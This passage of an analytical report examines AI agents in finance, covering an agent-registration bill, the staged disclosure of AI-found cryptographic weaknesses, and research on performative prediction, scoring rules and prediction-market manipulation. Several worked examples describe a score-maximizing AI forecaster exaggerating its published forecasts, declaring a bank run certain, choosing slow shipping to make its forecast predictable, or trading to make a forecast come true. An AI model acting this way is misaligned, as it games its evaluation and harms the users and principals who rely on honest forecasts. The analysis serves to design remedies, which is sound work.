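Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, put forward in June 2026, overlaps with this. Providers of agents would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of those meeting basic privacy and security standards. Genasci Smith and colleagues quote the draft as barring agents from acting in ways that benefit the provider's side "to the detriment of the user". They point out that the draft would require NIST, the US standards agency, to develop ways of verifying agents, but would not require registered providers to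 adopt them. In August the bill was still a discussion draft with uncertain prospects.

A court would have trouble applying the phrase about detriment if the followers were the agent's users. If the stock in the 20,000-share example is worth $12, the agent's early purchase was either a $20,000 detriment to them or part of a service that left them $130,000 better off than if they had received no advice. A law that bans detriment has to specify what the users' outcome is compared with. For trading ahead, the sensible comparison is with the same advice given before the deployer bought. If the comparison were with no advice, any amount of front-running would be allowed as long as the users still profited.

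### When the developer makes the news

All of this assumes that an agent's market power comes from its followers. A developer can also hold information that would move prices no matter who announced it, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held such information.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

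The public had learned of this piece by piece. The table combines that statement with the accounts in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) and *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

| When | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| "Recent months" | US government | The two companies' findings |
| November 30 | Public | A separate, theoretical attack by Anthropic's models on newer, quantum-resistant encryption |
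| December 2 | Public | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, with no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| December 5 | Public | Which two companies made the discoveries, and that the newer US standards are unaffected by them |

This is a disclosure sequence, meaning the order in which different groups learn of a finding and how much each group learns. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to establish who owns what, fell by as much as 14% on December 3, to below $51,000, according to Hedgeweek's *Bitcoin plunges 14% as US security warning raises encryption fears*. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks closed up 13.5% and 14% after the warning, according to The Standard's *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled*. Rumours about AI breaking encryption were already circulating, so the official warning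 may not account for all of these price changes.

There is no sign that either company traded on its findings, and both had a good reason to tell the government first, because publishing a working attack would help thieves before banks could change their systems. When a finding is harmless, a company need not tell the government first. In July, Anthropic published new attacks on two algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attacks did not affect any system in use. Telling everyone at once is fair with a stock tip but would be reckless with a dangerous discovery, so for weeks or months a small group knows something that the market doesn't.

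American law has an old principle for people in that position. In a 1961 case, the SEC said that corporate insiders must disclose what they know before they trade, or not trade if disclosure would be improper. Manabat traces how this became known as the "disclose or abstain" rule. The rule fits a cryptographic weakness well, but it binds only those who owe a duty to the people they trade with or to the source of the information. An engineer who secretly traded on her employer's discovery would be stealing from her employer, while a developer that traded on its own discovery would be using its own property. The Supreme Court has held that market participants owe each other no general duty to share what they know. Short sellers are likewise free to trade on their own research. The developer would have a weaker legal defense if it traded on the planned date of a government announcement, because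 officials would have told it the date in confidence.

The EU's rules on crypto markets cover more people, because they forbid anyone who obtains inside information through their work from trading on it. It is untested whether a company's own mathematical discovery counts as inside information about Bitcoin.

More openness would not be a simple fix. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for it instead of the National Security Agency. That would probably have made the warnings less confusing, but more people would have known before the public did. Partial disclosure also creates a problem. By December 5 everyone knew that some cryptography was weak, but only a few people knew whether Bitcoin's was, and after a 14% fall that knowledge could be worth more than it was before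 the warning. The companies can't safely publish it yet, but in the meantime they could publish the trading restrictions on themselves and their staff, though no current US rule requires them to.

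## What happens to a forecast when publishing it changes the outcome?

If deployers had to publish their agents' forecasts, anyone could check afterwards whether the forecasts came true. This is a good test of a rain forecast, because publishing it doesn't affect the weather, but it is a weaker test when people's responses to a forecast can change the outcome. For example, a newspaper that predicts a run on a bank may frighten depositors into starting one, and an agent that predicts a share price of $11 may attract buyers who push the price there.

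When publishing a forecast changes the outcome, the forecaster can often get the best accuracy score by publishing a number it knows to be wrong. This is true even if it only makes forecasts, has no stake in the outcome, and wants only a good accuracy score. An agent that also acts or holds a stake has further reasons to mislead.

### Stable forecasts and best-scoring forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard mathematical account of predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In one example, a bank judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

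In ordinary statistics, the data come from a source that doesn't react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues instead let each model, with parameters $\theta$, produce its own distribution of data $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. They judge a model by its average loss $\ell$ on the data it brings about, which they call its performative risk:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

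Because $\theta$ appears twice, a model's loss can fall either because it fits the data better or because it makes the data easier to fit. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produced, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk once its effect on the data is counted. For a single probability, a plainer term for this is "best-scoring".

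Suppose an event's true probability is $0.45 + 0.25p$ after someone publishes the forecast $p$. The only accurate forecast is 60%, because publishing it makes the true probability 60%. This is the fixed point, or stable forecast. If a forecaster first published 100%, the true probability would be 70%. Publishing 70% would then change it to 62.5%, and publishing 62.5% would change it to about 60.6%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges in this way if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data don't react too sharply to small changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

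### Why exaggeration scores better

A scoring rule scores a forecast according to what then happens. Let $S(p,q)$ be the average score for forecasting $p$ when the true probability is $q$. The rule is proper if $S(q,q) \geq S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, and strictly proper if only the honest forecast, $p = q$, reaches the maximum. Squared error, or the Brier score, is strictly proper when the forecaster tries to minimize it. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and developers use it in a different form to train language models.

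These guarantees assume that $q$ stays put while the forecaster chooses $p$. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected squared error into two parts that show what goes wrong otherwise. If $Y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-p)^2] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

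The term $(p-q)^2$ is the forecast's inaccuracy, and $q(1-q)$ is the event's uncertainty, which is greatest when $q$ is 50%. A rain forecaster can reduce only the inaccuracy, but a forecaster whose words change $q$ can also reduce the uncertainty by moving $q$ towards 0% or 100%.

In the example, forecasting 60% gives an inaccuracy of zero and an uncertainty of 0.24, for a total of 0.24. Forecasting 65% raises the true probability to 61.25%. The inaccuracy rises to about 0.0014, but the uncertainty falls to 0.2373, so the total falls slightly to 0.2388. This is the lowest possible total, so 65% is the best-scoring forecast.

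The incentive grows quickly with influence. If the true probability is $0.3 + 0.5p$, the fixed point is still 60%, but the expected squared error is $0.3 - 0.1p$. This falls as $p$ rises, so the forecaster does best by announcing 100%, even though it knows the event will then happen only 80% of the time. Its expected penalty is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast of 60%.

Both examples have the form $q = p^* + a(p - p^*)$, where $p^*$ is the fixed point and the slope $a$ is how far the truth moves for each point of movement in the forecast. For slopes below one half, the best-scoring forecast (as long as it lies between 0 and 100%) is

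$$p = p^* + \frac{a\,(p^* - \tfrac{1}{2})}{1 - 2a}$$

The forecaster therefore exaggerates away from 50%, and reports honestly only if the fixed point is 50% or the forecast has no influence.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, extend a similar result beyond squared error to every strictly proper scoring rule that is smooth enough. They prove that if the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out set of smooth curves, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 100% is zero. The squared-error formula gives the intuition. Close to a fixed point, the penalty for a small exaggeration is proportional to its square, while the gain from a more predictable event is proportional to the exaggeration itself, so the gain is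 larger if the exaggeration is small enough.

### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

A forecast can also have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that publishes the probability $p$ of a run on a bank. Depositors read it, and the true probability becomes

$$q = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all exactly accurate. If a newspaper published 10%, the bank would be fairly safe, and if it published 90%, the bank would be in serious trouble, even though the bank's loans would be the same in both cases.

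If the newspaper kept correcting its forecast to match the latest true probability, the forecast would settle at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above, so the first guess would determine which probability the bank ended up with. A proper scoring rule would not lead the newspaper to the better outcome either. Squared error gives the same penalty of 0.09 at 10% and 90%, and a larger penalty of 0.24 at 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper rule, a fixed point between two others never scores best of the three.

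The best-scoring forecast is 100%. Publishing it makes the true probability of a bank run 94.6% and the penalty only 0.054, while any forecast below 60% has a penalty of at least about 0.078. An AI that optimized only for its accuracy score would announce that a bank run was certain, even though it could have published an accurate forecast of 10%.

The example is artificial, and real depositors don't follow a cubic curve. But it needs only the fairly ordinary assumption that people are more likely to withdraw money when they expect others to.

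### How large the error can be, and how to shrink it

Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an accurate forecast of $p$. In the two-outcome case, the error bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive amounts to

$$|p - q| \leq |a| \cdot \frac{|G'(p)|}{G''(p)}$$

where $a$ is the slope at $p$. $G'(p)$ measures how much the forecaster gains by moving the event towards more profitable probabilities, and $G''(p)$ measures how heavily the rule punishes a misreport. For squared error the right-hand side is $|a| \cdot |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. At a slope of 0.25 and a forecast of 65%, this gives 3.75 percentage points, exactly the error in the example. The error can never exceed half the slope, so a forecaster with a slope of 0.02 is off by at most one point.

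The formula also suggests fixing the problem by choosing a scoring rule for which $G'/G''$ is small everywhere. With an exponential rule, $G(p) = e^{Kp}/K$, the ratio is $1/K$, so raising $K$ brings the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses audits instead. The forecaster receives a penalty if an auditor catches it misreporting, which is more likely the further its forecast is from the fixed point. The table assumes that the expected penalty is twice the square of that distance. Each cell gives the best-scoring forecast and the true probability that results.

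| Scoring rule | Slope 0.25 | Slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 65%, truth 61.25% | 100%, truth 80% |
| Logarithmic score | 64.6%, truth 61.1% | 82.4%, truth 71.2% |
| Squared error with audits | 61%, truth 60.25% | 62.5%, truth 61.25% |
| Exponential rule, $K = 25$ | 61.3%, truth 60.3% | 64%, truth 62% |

Audits work well here, but they require an auditor who already has a good idea of the right answer, as Chan acknowledges, and an auditor who could compute the fixed point wouldn't need the forecast.

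Another drawback of the exponential rule is that it penalizes misreporting very unevenly. At $K = 25$, the penalty for misreporting by one point is about 485 million times as large when the truth is 90% as when it is 10%. A human expert would see no reason to be careful about low probabilities, and an AI trained on the rule might never learn to estimate them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a tight guarantee of accuracy has rewards that vary this extremely. The exponential rule also gives higher scores for accurate forecasts of high probabilities, so whoever chose which outcome $p$ refers to would be choosing between panic and calm. The rule would steer the newspaper to forecast a 90% chance of a bank run if $p$ is the chance of a run, and a 10% chance of a run if $p$ is the chance that there is none.

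Changing how a developer trains the forecaster may be more practical. Training that adjusts each forecast to fit the outcomes that occurred, and treats those outcomes as given, should lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Training that tries out different forecasts and reinforces the ones that score well, as reinforcement learning does, rewards influence over the outcome. A developer that trained twenty versions in the safer way could still select for influence by keeping the one with the best published record.

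### Why three outcomes are harder

The exponential repair works only for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a stock can rise, fall or stay flat. A forecast is then three probabilities that add up to one, which we can picture as a point in a triangle. $G$ is a bowl-shaped surface above the triangle, and its contour lines connect accurate forecasts that earn the same expected score.

A scoring rule can be pictured as a bowl whose height at each forecast is the score an honest forecaster would expect there. A forecaster can misreport by moving along one of the bowl's contour lines, and where the line is nearly straight, it loses almost no expected score by doing so. If readers react to the misreport in a way that pushes the true probabilities uphill, towards a more predictable result, the forecaster gains from misreporting. Making the bowl steeper doesn't help, because it increases the reward for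 moving uphill along with the penalty for misreporting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such bowl has a stretch of contour straight enough for this to work. With only two outcomes, the forecaster can't misreport in this way, because forecasts lie along a single line and there is no sideways direction.

The theorem shows that for every scoring rule, some pattern of reactions defeats it, but not that ordinary readers react that way. The error the proof guarantees is also small, about 0.013 times the slope when influence is weak. The paper's simulations are more worrying. They used a quadratic scoring rule (equivalent to squared error), five possible outcomes and randomly generated reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the best-scoring forecast differed from the truth, on average, by the equivalent of moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. But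 these random reactions probably give the forecaster more influence than most real forecasters have.

### Performative power as a threshold

All these errors depend on how much influence the forecaster has, so it would be useful to measure that directly. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure for firms that run predictive systems:

$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i,\, z_i^{f})\big]$$

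Here $n$ is the number of people or things that the firm might affect, $z_i$ describes one of them now, $z_i^{f}$ describes the same one if the firm took action $f$, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. Performative power is the average change that the firm could cause with its most consequential available action. In the running example, if the published forecast is now 60%, the forecaster could change the true probability most by publishing 0%, which would lower it to 45%. The forecaster's power is therefore 15 percentage points, or 30 if the slope is 0.5.

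Hardt and colleagues prove that steering people, instead of just learning from existing data, can improve a firm's score by at most $4LP$, where $L$ measures how sensitive the firm's loss is to changes in the data. A firm with little power $P$ therefore has little reason to steer. In the example, doubling the slope from 0.25 to 0.5 raises the gain from exaggeration 32-fold, from 0.00125 to 0.04.

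This is a good argument for using performative power as the threshold for a disclosure duty. A chatbot whose opinion of Ford doesn't affect the share price could be exempt, while an agent whose recommendation moves a thinly traded stock by 10% would have to disclose. The European threshold, 0.5% of a company's shares, doesn't measure this influence. A regulator using performative power also wouldn't need to define the market or understand the deployer's model. Performative power is defined as the largest possible effect, so any measured effect is a lower bound. If the recommendation in the 20,000-share example lifts the price from $10 to $11, the agent's power over that price is at least $1.

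The threshold would need careful drafting because the measure is an average over a group and depends on which group is chosen. If 1,000 followers each buy 100 shares on an agent's advice, its power over them is at least 100 shares per person, but averaged over an app's ten million customers it is a hundredth of a share. The effect on the price is the same either way, which is a reason to measure the price, separately for each stock.

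Competition complicates the threshold further. In the stylised models that Hardt and colleagues study, a monopolist that personalises its decisions has the most power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. But if firms coordinate, their power adds up. Ten deployers running the same model might coordinate without meaning to, so each could fall below the threshold while together they moved the price as much as a single large firm.

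### When many people use the same model

Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, describe what a widely shared model could do to a market. They study market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell an asset. A market maker may not publish forecasts, but its quotes reveal what it thinks the asset is worth. They assume that the price $s_t$ drifts towards the valuation $r_t$ implied by the prevailing model:

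$$ds_t = \epsilon\,(r_t - s_t)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the strength of the pull and $\sigma\,dW_t$ is random noise. If the price is $10, the model's valuation stays at $12 and $\epsilon$ is 0.5 per day, the expected price is about $10.79 after one day and $11.26 after two. The expected price moves toward $12 whether or not the asset is worth that much.

Traders who know about the drift can profit from those who don't. In the simplest version of the model, the only stable strategy is to quote around the current price and take no view on its direction, since any view creates a drift that others can exploit. A forecast that the price will stay the same is stable, but useless to a customer deciding what to buy. Kleitsikas and colleagues assume the price equation and test their strategies only in simulations, so their results explain how a shared valuation might become self-fulfilling,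 but not how often it does.

*Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) asks whether anyone could detect such feedback before releasing a model. Suppose the next price change is $\mu(H) + \beta A$ plus noise, where $H$ is the market's history, $A$ is the trading that the forecast sets off, and $\beta$ is the effect of that trading. In historical data from before the model's release, $A$ is zero, so no amount of that data is enough to estimate $\beta$ or to determine how accurate the forecasts will be once people act on them.

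Schmitt also shows that historical tests can rank models in the wrong order. In one example, a bold model relays all of a signal and a cautious model relays a quarter of it. On historical data, the bold model has an average squared error of 0.25 and the cautious one 0.81. But trading on the signal pushes prices against it, so when everyone follows the forecasts, the errors are 2.07 for the bold model and 0.42 for the cautious one. The cautious model becomes more accurate once adoption passes about 44%. Wang tested language models on recorded prices, so that test also couldn't show how the models would perform with many followers.

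To measure how its recommendations affect prices, a deployer could withhold a random half of them and compare what happens to the prices. Historical data can't provide this measurement. In Schmitt's linear model, the uncertainty in the estimate of $\beta$ shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. The experiment would also give a regulator the lower bound it needs for a threshold based on performative power. Schmitt warns that institutions could use such estimates to trade more effectively against less sophisticated investors, so perhaps the deployer should not be the only one to see the results.

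### Forecasts that say "if"

Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a Covid forecast. If the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. If it is one half or lower, the government does nothing and there are many. Because the response changes abruptly at one half, there is no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still accurate after the government responds to it.

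A conditional forecast can stay true even if publishing it changes the outcome. For example, a forecast might predict many cases of a disease without social distancing and few with it. Both predictions hold whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the number of cases only through distancing, and nothing else influences both distancing and the number of cases.

An agent could similarly say that a stock's price will be about $11 today if the agent's followers buy 100,000 shares and about $10 if they don't. Followers could then see that their own buying would cause the expected rise, which they couldn't learn from a forecast of $11 alone.

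Conditional forecasts still need scoring rules that reward honesty. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success, and the true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the company picks the better project and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for the better project and 25% for the other, the company picks the other, which is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the false report because nobody tries the better project. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail in this way.

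Their most general remedy is to estimate the event's uncertainty and subtract it from the penalty, so that the forecaster is penalized only for inaccuracy. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from making an event more predictable, and every fixed point scores equally well. But the estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, which is feasible for thousands of similar loans but not for one bank on a particular weekend. The remedy also can't detect a false forecast about a project that nobody chooses.

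### What a duty to publish first would guarantee

If the agent had to publish its forecasts before the outcome, there would be a record of what it said and when. Over many forecasts, outsiders could use that record to catch exaggeration. At a slope of 0.5, the forecaster that always says 100% would soon be visibly wrong. But at a slope of 0.25, events that it forecast at 65% would happen 61.25% of the time, and a checker would need nearly 700 comparable forecasts before the gap was twice the standard error.

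The duty would not make the forecasts accurate, because an agent rewarded for its published record would have the same incentive to exaggerate. It also would not help the bank, because a newspaper could comply just as well by publishing 10% as by publishing 90%.

Even a perfectly accurate forecast may be worth little. Suppose an agent's followers can buy up to 100,000 shares and keep buying until the price reaches the agent's forecast. In the linear example, every forecast from $10 to $11 then comes true. A follower who buys at $10.90 because of an accurate forecast of $11 still loses money if the stock is worth $10. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictors can shape outcomes while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from what then happens, and asks whether such predictors are valuable.

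A duty to publish forecasts would also have to specify which number the agent must publish. Chan models an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If her chance of winning is 90% before any forecast is published, publishing 90% reduces it to about 64%. Publishing about 78% would be accurate, because her chance would then fall to that number. Chan counts any report other than the original 90% as manipulation, while Oesterheld and colleagues would treat 78% as the honest answer. Voters deciding whether to turn out would be better served by 78%, but an auditor who looked at the agent's private estimate would find 90%. A rule could require the agent to publish both numbers, but voters might react differently to the pair than to either one alone.

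## What changes when the forecaster can also act on the outcome?

The newspaper in the bank-run example could change the outcome only through its readers. An agent that trades or buys can change an outcome itself, even if nobody reads its forecast.

Suppose the $10 stock has drifted up to $10.45, and an agent has committed to a 90% chance that it will close at $10.50 or higher today. The agent's penalty is $10,000 times the squared error of its forecast, so it pays $8,100 if the stock closes at $10.45 and $100 if it closes at $10.50. With the price impact assumed earlier, the agent can raise the price to $10.50 by buying 5,000 shares just before the close, then sell them the next morning. In the linear model, its only expense is trading costs, about $50 at the rate in Wang's simulation. The agent therefore spends about $50 to reduce its penalty by $8,000, and its public record shows a good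 forecast.

The main objection to making an agent commit to a forecast before it acts is that penalizing it for being wrong gives it a reason to steer the outcome toward its forecast.

### The incentive to make a forecast come true

Let $p$ be the committed forecast, $q$ the event's true probability and $K$ the largest possible penalty. The agent pays $K(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected penalty is

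$$K\big[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\big] = K\big[p^2 - q(2p-1)\big]$$

After the commitment, only $q$ can still change. The agent gains $K(2p-1)$ for each unit by which it raises $q$, where a unit is the whole distance from 0 to 100%. If it forecast more than 50%, it wants the event to happen. If it forecast less, it wants to prevent it. If the agent also has a position that pays $B$ when the event happens, its gain per unit is

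$$B + K(2p-1)$$

The table shows what one extra percentage point of probability is worth to the agent when $K$ is $10,000.

| Committed forecast | No position | Gains $10,000 if the event happens | Loses $10,000 if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$80 | +$20 | −$180 |
| 50% | $0 | +$100 | −$100 |
| 90% | +$80 | +$180 | −$20 |

In the bottom right cell, the agent has forecast the event at 90% and still gains by preventing it. If $B$ is larger than $K$, the agent's position determines which outcome it has reason to bring about, whatever it forecast. An agent holding 20,000 shares gains $20,000 from a lasting $1 rise, so a $10,000 penalty would not make it worthwhile for the agent to prevent that rise.

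An agent that can plan its forecast and its actions together can also reduce its expected penalty by making the event more predictable. If it forecasts honestly, that penalty is $Kq(1-q)$ for an event with probability $q$, or $0.25K$ at 50%. Moving the probability to either 90% or 10% cuts the penalty to $0.09K$.

For example, a company might ask an agent to order a machine part and forecast whether it will arrive by Friday. The chance is 50% with ordinary shipping, 90% with a $500 courier and 10% with the slowest service. With $K$ at $10,000, switching from ordinary shipping to either alternative reduces the expected penalty by $1,600, but the courier costs $500. An agent that cares only about its score and its spending will choose the slowest service and accurately forecast that the part will probably be late. The rule rewards the agent for making the delivery predictable, even though the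 company would be better off with ordinary shipping and a less accurate forecast.

A long record of forecasts can expose exaggeration by a forecaster that influences outcomes only through its readers, but an agent that acts can make the frequencies match its forecasts. Suppose that shifting a probability by $e$ costs the agent $2Ke^2$, and that an event would have a 60% chance if left alone. The agent does best by forecasting 70% and then raising the chance to 70%, for a total cost of $0.23K$ instead of $0.24K$. Events it forecasts at 70% will then happen 70% of the time, so an auditor would need to know that the chance was 60% without the agent to notice its influence.

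Sealing the forecast doesn't help either, because the agent knows what it committed to. The commitment can also give the agent a reason to influence the outcome even after it has changed its mind. If it committed to 90% and then learned that the true chance was 20%, it would still gain $0.8K$ per unit by pushing the probability up. An agent free to revise its forecast to 20% would have no reason to push it up.

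### Paying forecasters not to sabotage

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, worry that a market on terrorist attacks could encourage an attack, and that a company's internal market on a product launch could encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that are undesirable for the principal, the person who wants the forecasts.

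With one forecaster and a yes-or-no event, a bonus is enough to remove the incentive to cause a delay. Suppose the company pays the purchasing agent an extra $K$ whenever the part arrives on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so an honest forecast still earns the best score, but the agent's gain per unit becomes $K + K(2p-1) = 2Kp$. This is never negative, so the agent never profits from delay.

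Bonuses become expensive when there are many forecasters. A common kind of prediction market pays each trader her own score minus the score of the forecast she replaced. A trader who corrects a forecast from 80% to 60% gains $0.4K$ for each unit the event's probability falls, even though her correction was honest. A shared bonus would appear in both scores and cancel out, so each trader needs her own bonus. Shi and colleagues prove that with $n$ forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism costs, in the worst case, on the order of $n$ times as much as one that isn't.

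The bonus makes every way of causing a delay unprofitable, so no one has to list them. Setting the bonus does require knowing what the principal wants and what else the agent stands to gain. If the agent's deployer would make $50,000 from a late delivery, the bonus has to be $60,000 to rule out sabotage at every possible forecast. Shi and colleagues extend their results to principals whose preferences are uncertain and to agents with restricted actions, and find similar overpayment.

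For a share price, it may not be clear whose preferences should count, because followers who already own the stock want it to rise, while those about to buy want it to fall first.

### Subtracting an outside interest

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers forecasters who have a stake in the decision their forecast informs. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is too likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a kickback, so he has a reason to predict rain.

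Under Boutilier's compensation rule, the mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever he gains from her decision. If the kickback is $500, she deducts $500 whenever she books the hall. The forecaster's total income is then the proper score, so he does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that only payment rules of this form make honesty optimal in this setting. The mayor needn't reveal in advance how much rain would make her choose the hall, but the forecaster must be able to verify her decision afterwards.

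The forecaster might prefer not to take part, since a deduction can leave him owing money. To be sure he takes part, the mayor may have to pay him as much as the largest difference her choice could make to him. A law requiring forecasts would avoid this cost.

The mayor must also know the size of the kickback. If she knows each of the forecaster's possible gains only to within a range $100 wide, he can gain at most $200 by lying, or $100 if she always uses the same point in each range, such as the bottom. Under squared error, a lie of size $d$ costs him $Kd^2$. With $K$ at $10,000, his forecast stays within about 14 percentage points of the truth in the first case and 10 in the second. The range could be much wider for a deployer with undisclosed positions, which is an argument for disclosing conflicts even when nobody expects the customer to read the disclosure.

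Boutilier's forecaster can influence the mayor but can't make it rain. If an agent can act on the outcome, deducting all its position's gains and losses from its pay removes $B$ from the formula but leaves $K(2p-1)$. A regulator that knew the position well enough to do this could achieve the same thing more simply by forbidding the position.

When the principal doesn't know each expert's stake, no finite budget can guarantee an undistorted decision. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove this for a city that asks $n$ experts about flood risk before deciding how much to spend on barriers. Some experts have ties to builders and others own land that the barriers would devalue. If spending rises by $\ell$ for each unit of average forecast risk, the worst-case distortion is at least roughly

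$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\ell^2}{n}$$

where $\gamma$ limits the experts' combined stakes and $\beta$ is the budget for paying them. Doubling the budget halves the minimum distortion. Wüthrich and colleagues also design a payment rule that comes close to this limit by concentrating its rewards where a small change in the forecast would change the decision most.

Adding experts helps only if their combined stakes stay the same. If the city consulted ten agents and each had the same stake in the decision as the first, $\gamma$ would grow as fast as $n$ and the benefit would vanish. Bribes are easier to handle because the builder has a limited amount to gain, so a city with a large enough budget can make honesty worth more than any bribe the builder would profit from paying. But these experts, like Boutilier's, can't affect the flood.

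### Scores that acting can't improve

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters, where one's gain is another's loss. This removes the incentive, shown in the earlier example of the two projects, to steer the principal towards the most predictable action. With two forecasters, each can receive its own score minus its rival's, so if they agree, both get zero however predictable the outcome is.

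The same subtraction would help with forecasters that act. If their forecasts are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first gains $2K(p_1-p_2)$ for each unit by which it raises the event's probability. This gain is zero when the forecasts agree, but when they differ, each forecaster gains by moving the probability towards its own forecast. The subtraction does not change the incentive from any outside position a forecaster holds. It also requires the forecasters to have separate owners, because if one deployer owned both, their scores would always add up to zero and the deployer would have no financial reason to make either accurate.

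Another option is to score the agent on something it can't affect. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) describes a mechanism in which the principal has private evidence about an option, such as a product she might launch. She asks the forecasters to predict that evidence, scores them against it, and uses their predictions to choose. Their pay then doesn't depend on which product she launches or how well it sells.

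If the agent can also act, the principal would need to record the evidence before the agent could tamper with it, and prevent anyone who had seen it from telling the agent. This removes $K(2p-1)$ without anyone having to list the agent's possible actions, but it makes the score less sensitive to what the forecaster believes. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the evidence correctly indicates the outcome two-thirds of the time. A forecaster who thinks a product has a 90% chance of success should therefore report about a 63% chance of favourable evidence, and one who thinks it has a 50% chance should report 50%. Differences in belief shrink to a third of their size in the reports, so under squared error a given lie lowers the expected score by only a ninth as much, and the principal would need a penalty nine times as large to discourage it equally.

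### When traders decide the result

Prediction markets often attract people who can influence the event, partly because those people know most about it. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an earnings call by reciting a list of words, including "staking" and "Web3". People had been betting on which words would come up on the call, in a market worth $84,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Armstrong could decide the outcome of those bets whether or not he had money on them.

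*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses the smallest version of this problem, in which Alice and Bob each have a private opinion on a yes-or-no question. Alice trades first, then Bob may trade, and then both vote. The contract pays the average vote, so it's worth 1 if both vote yes and one half if they disagree.

The price starts at 0.50. Under squared-error scoring, Alice can raise it to 0.75 and commit herself financially to voting yes. Bob then earns $0.0625K$ by raising the price to 1 and voting yes too. He would earn the same by returning the price to 0.50 and voting no, so 0.75 is the highest price at which he has no reason to oppose her. When both vote yes, Alice earns $0.1875K$. Bob's vote now depends on her trade rather than his own opinion. The final price matches the result only because the traders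 fixed the result.

Alice's trades reveal more information when Bob is unlikely to trade. In one calculated case, she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob favours yes. She sets a price that honestly reflects the expected vote only if the chance that Bob will trade is below about 5%. Above that, she aims for collusion. They can collude without talking to each other, so a rule against agents exchanging messages wouldn't prevent it.

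Two traders with half the votes each are an extreme case, as Chakraborty and Das acknowledge. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, design a mechanism for groups whose members first forecast the effects of two projects and then vote on them. Its result approaches the best possible one as the total benefit grows relative to the largest benefit to any single member. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks slowly, though, and cutting it to a quarter takes a ratio 32 times as large. The mechanism also requires some information about the members' preferences, and it offers little protection if one deployer has most of the money at stake.

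The clearest recent example is a Bitcoin contract that the prediction market Polymarket launched on February 12, 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who owns the contract can buy Bitcoin in the final seconds to make it pay. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs that many traders did this.

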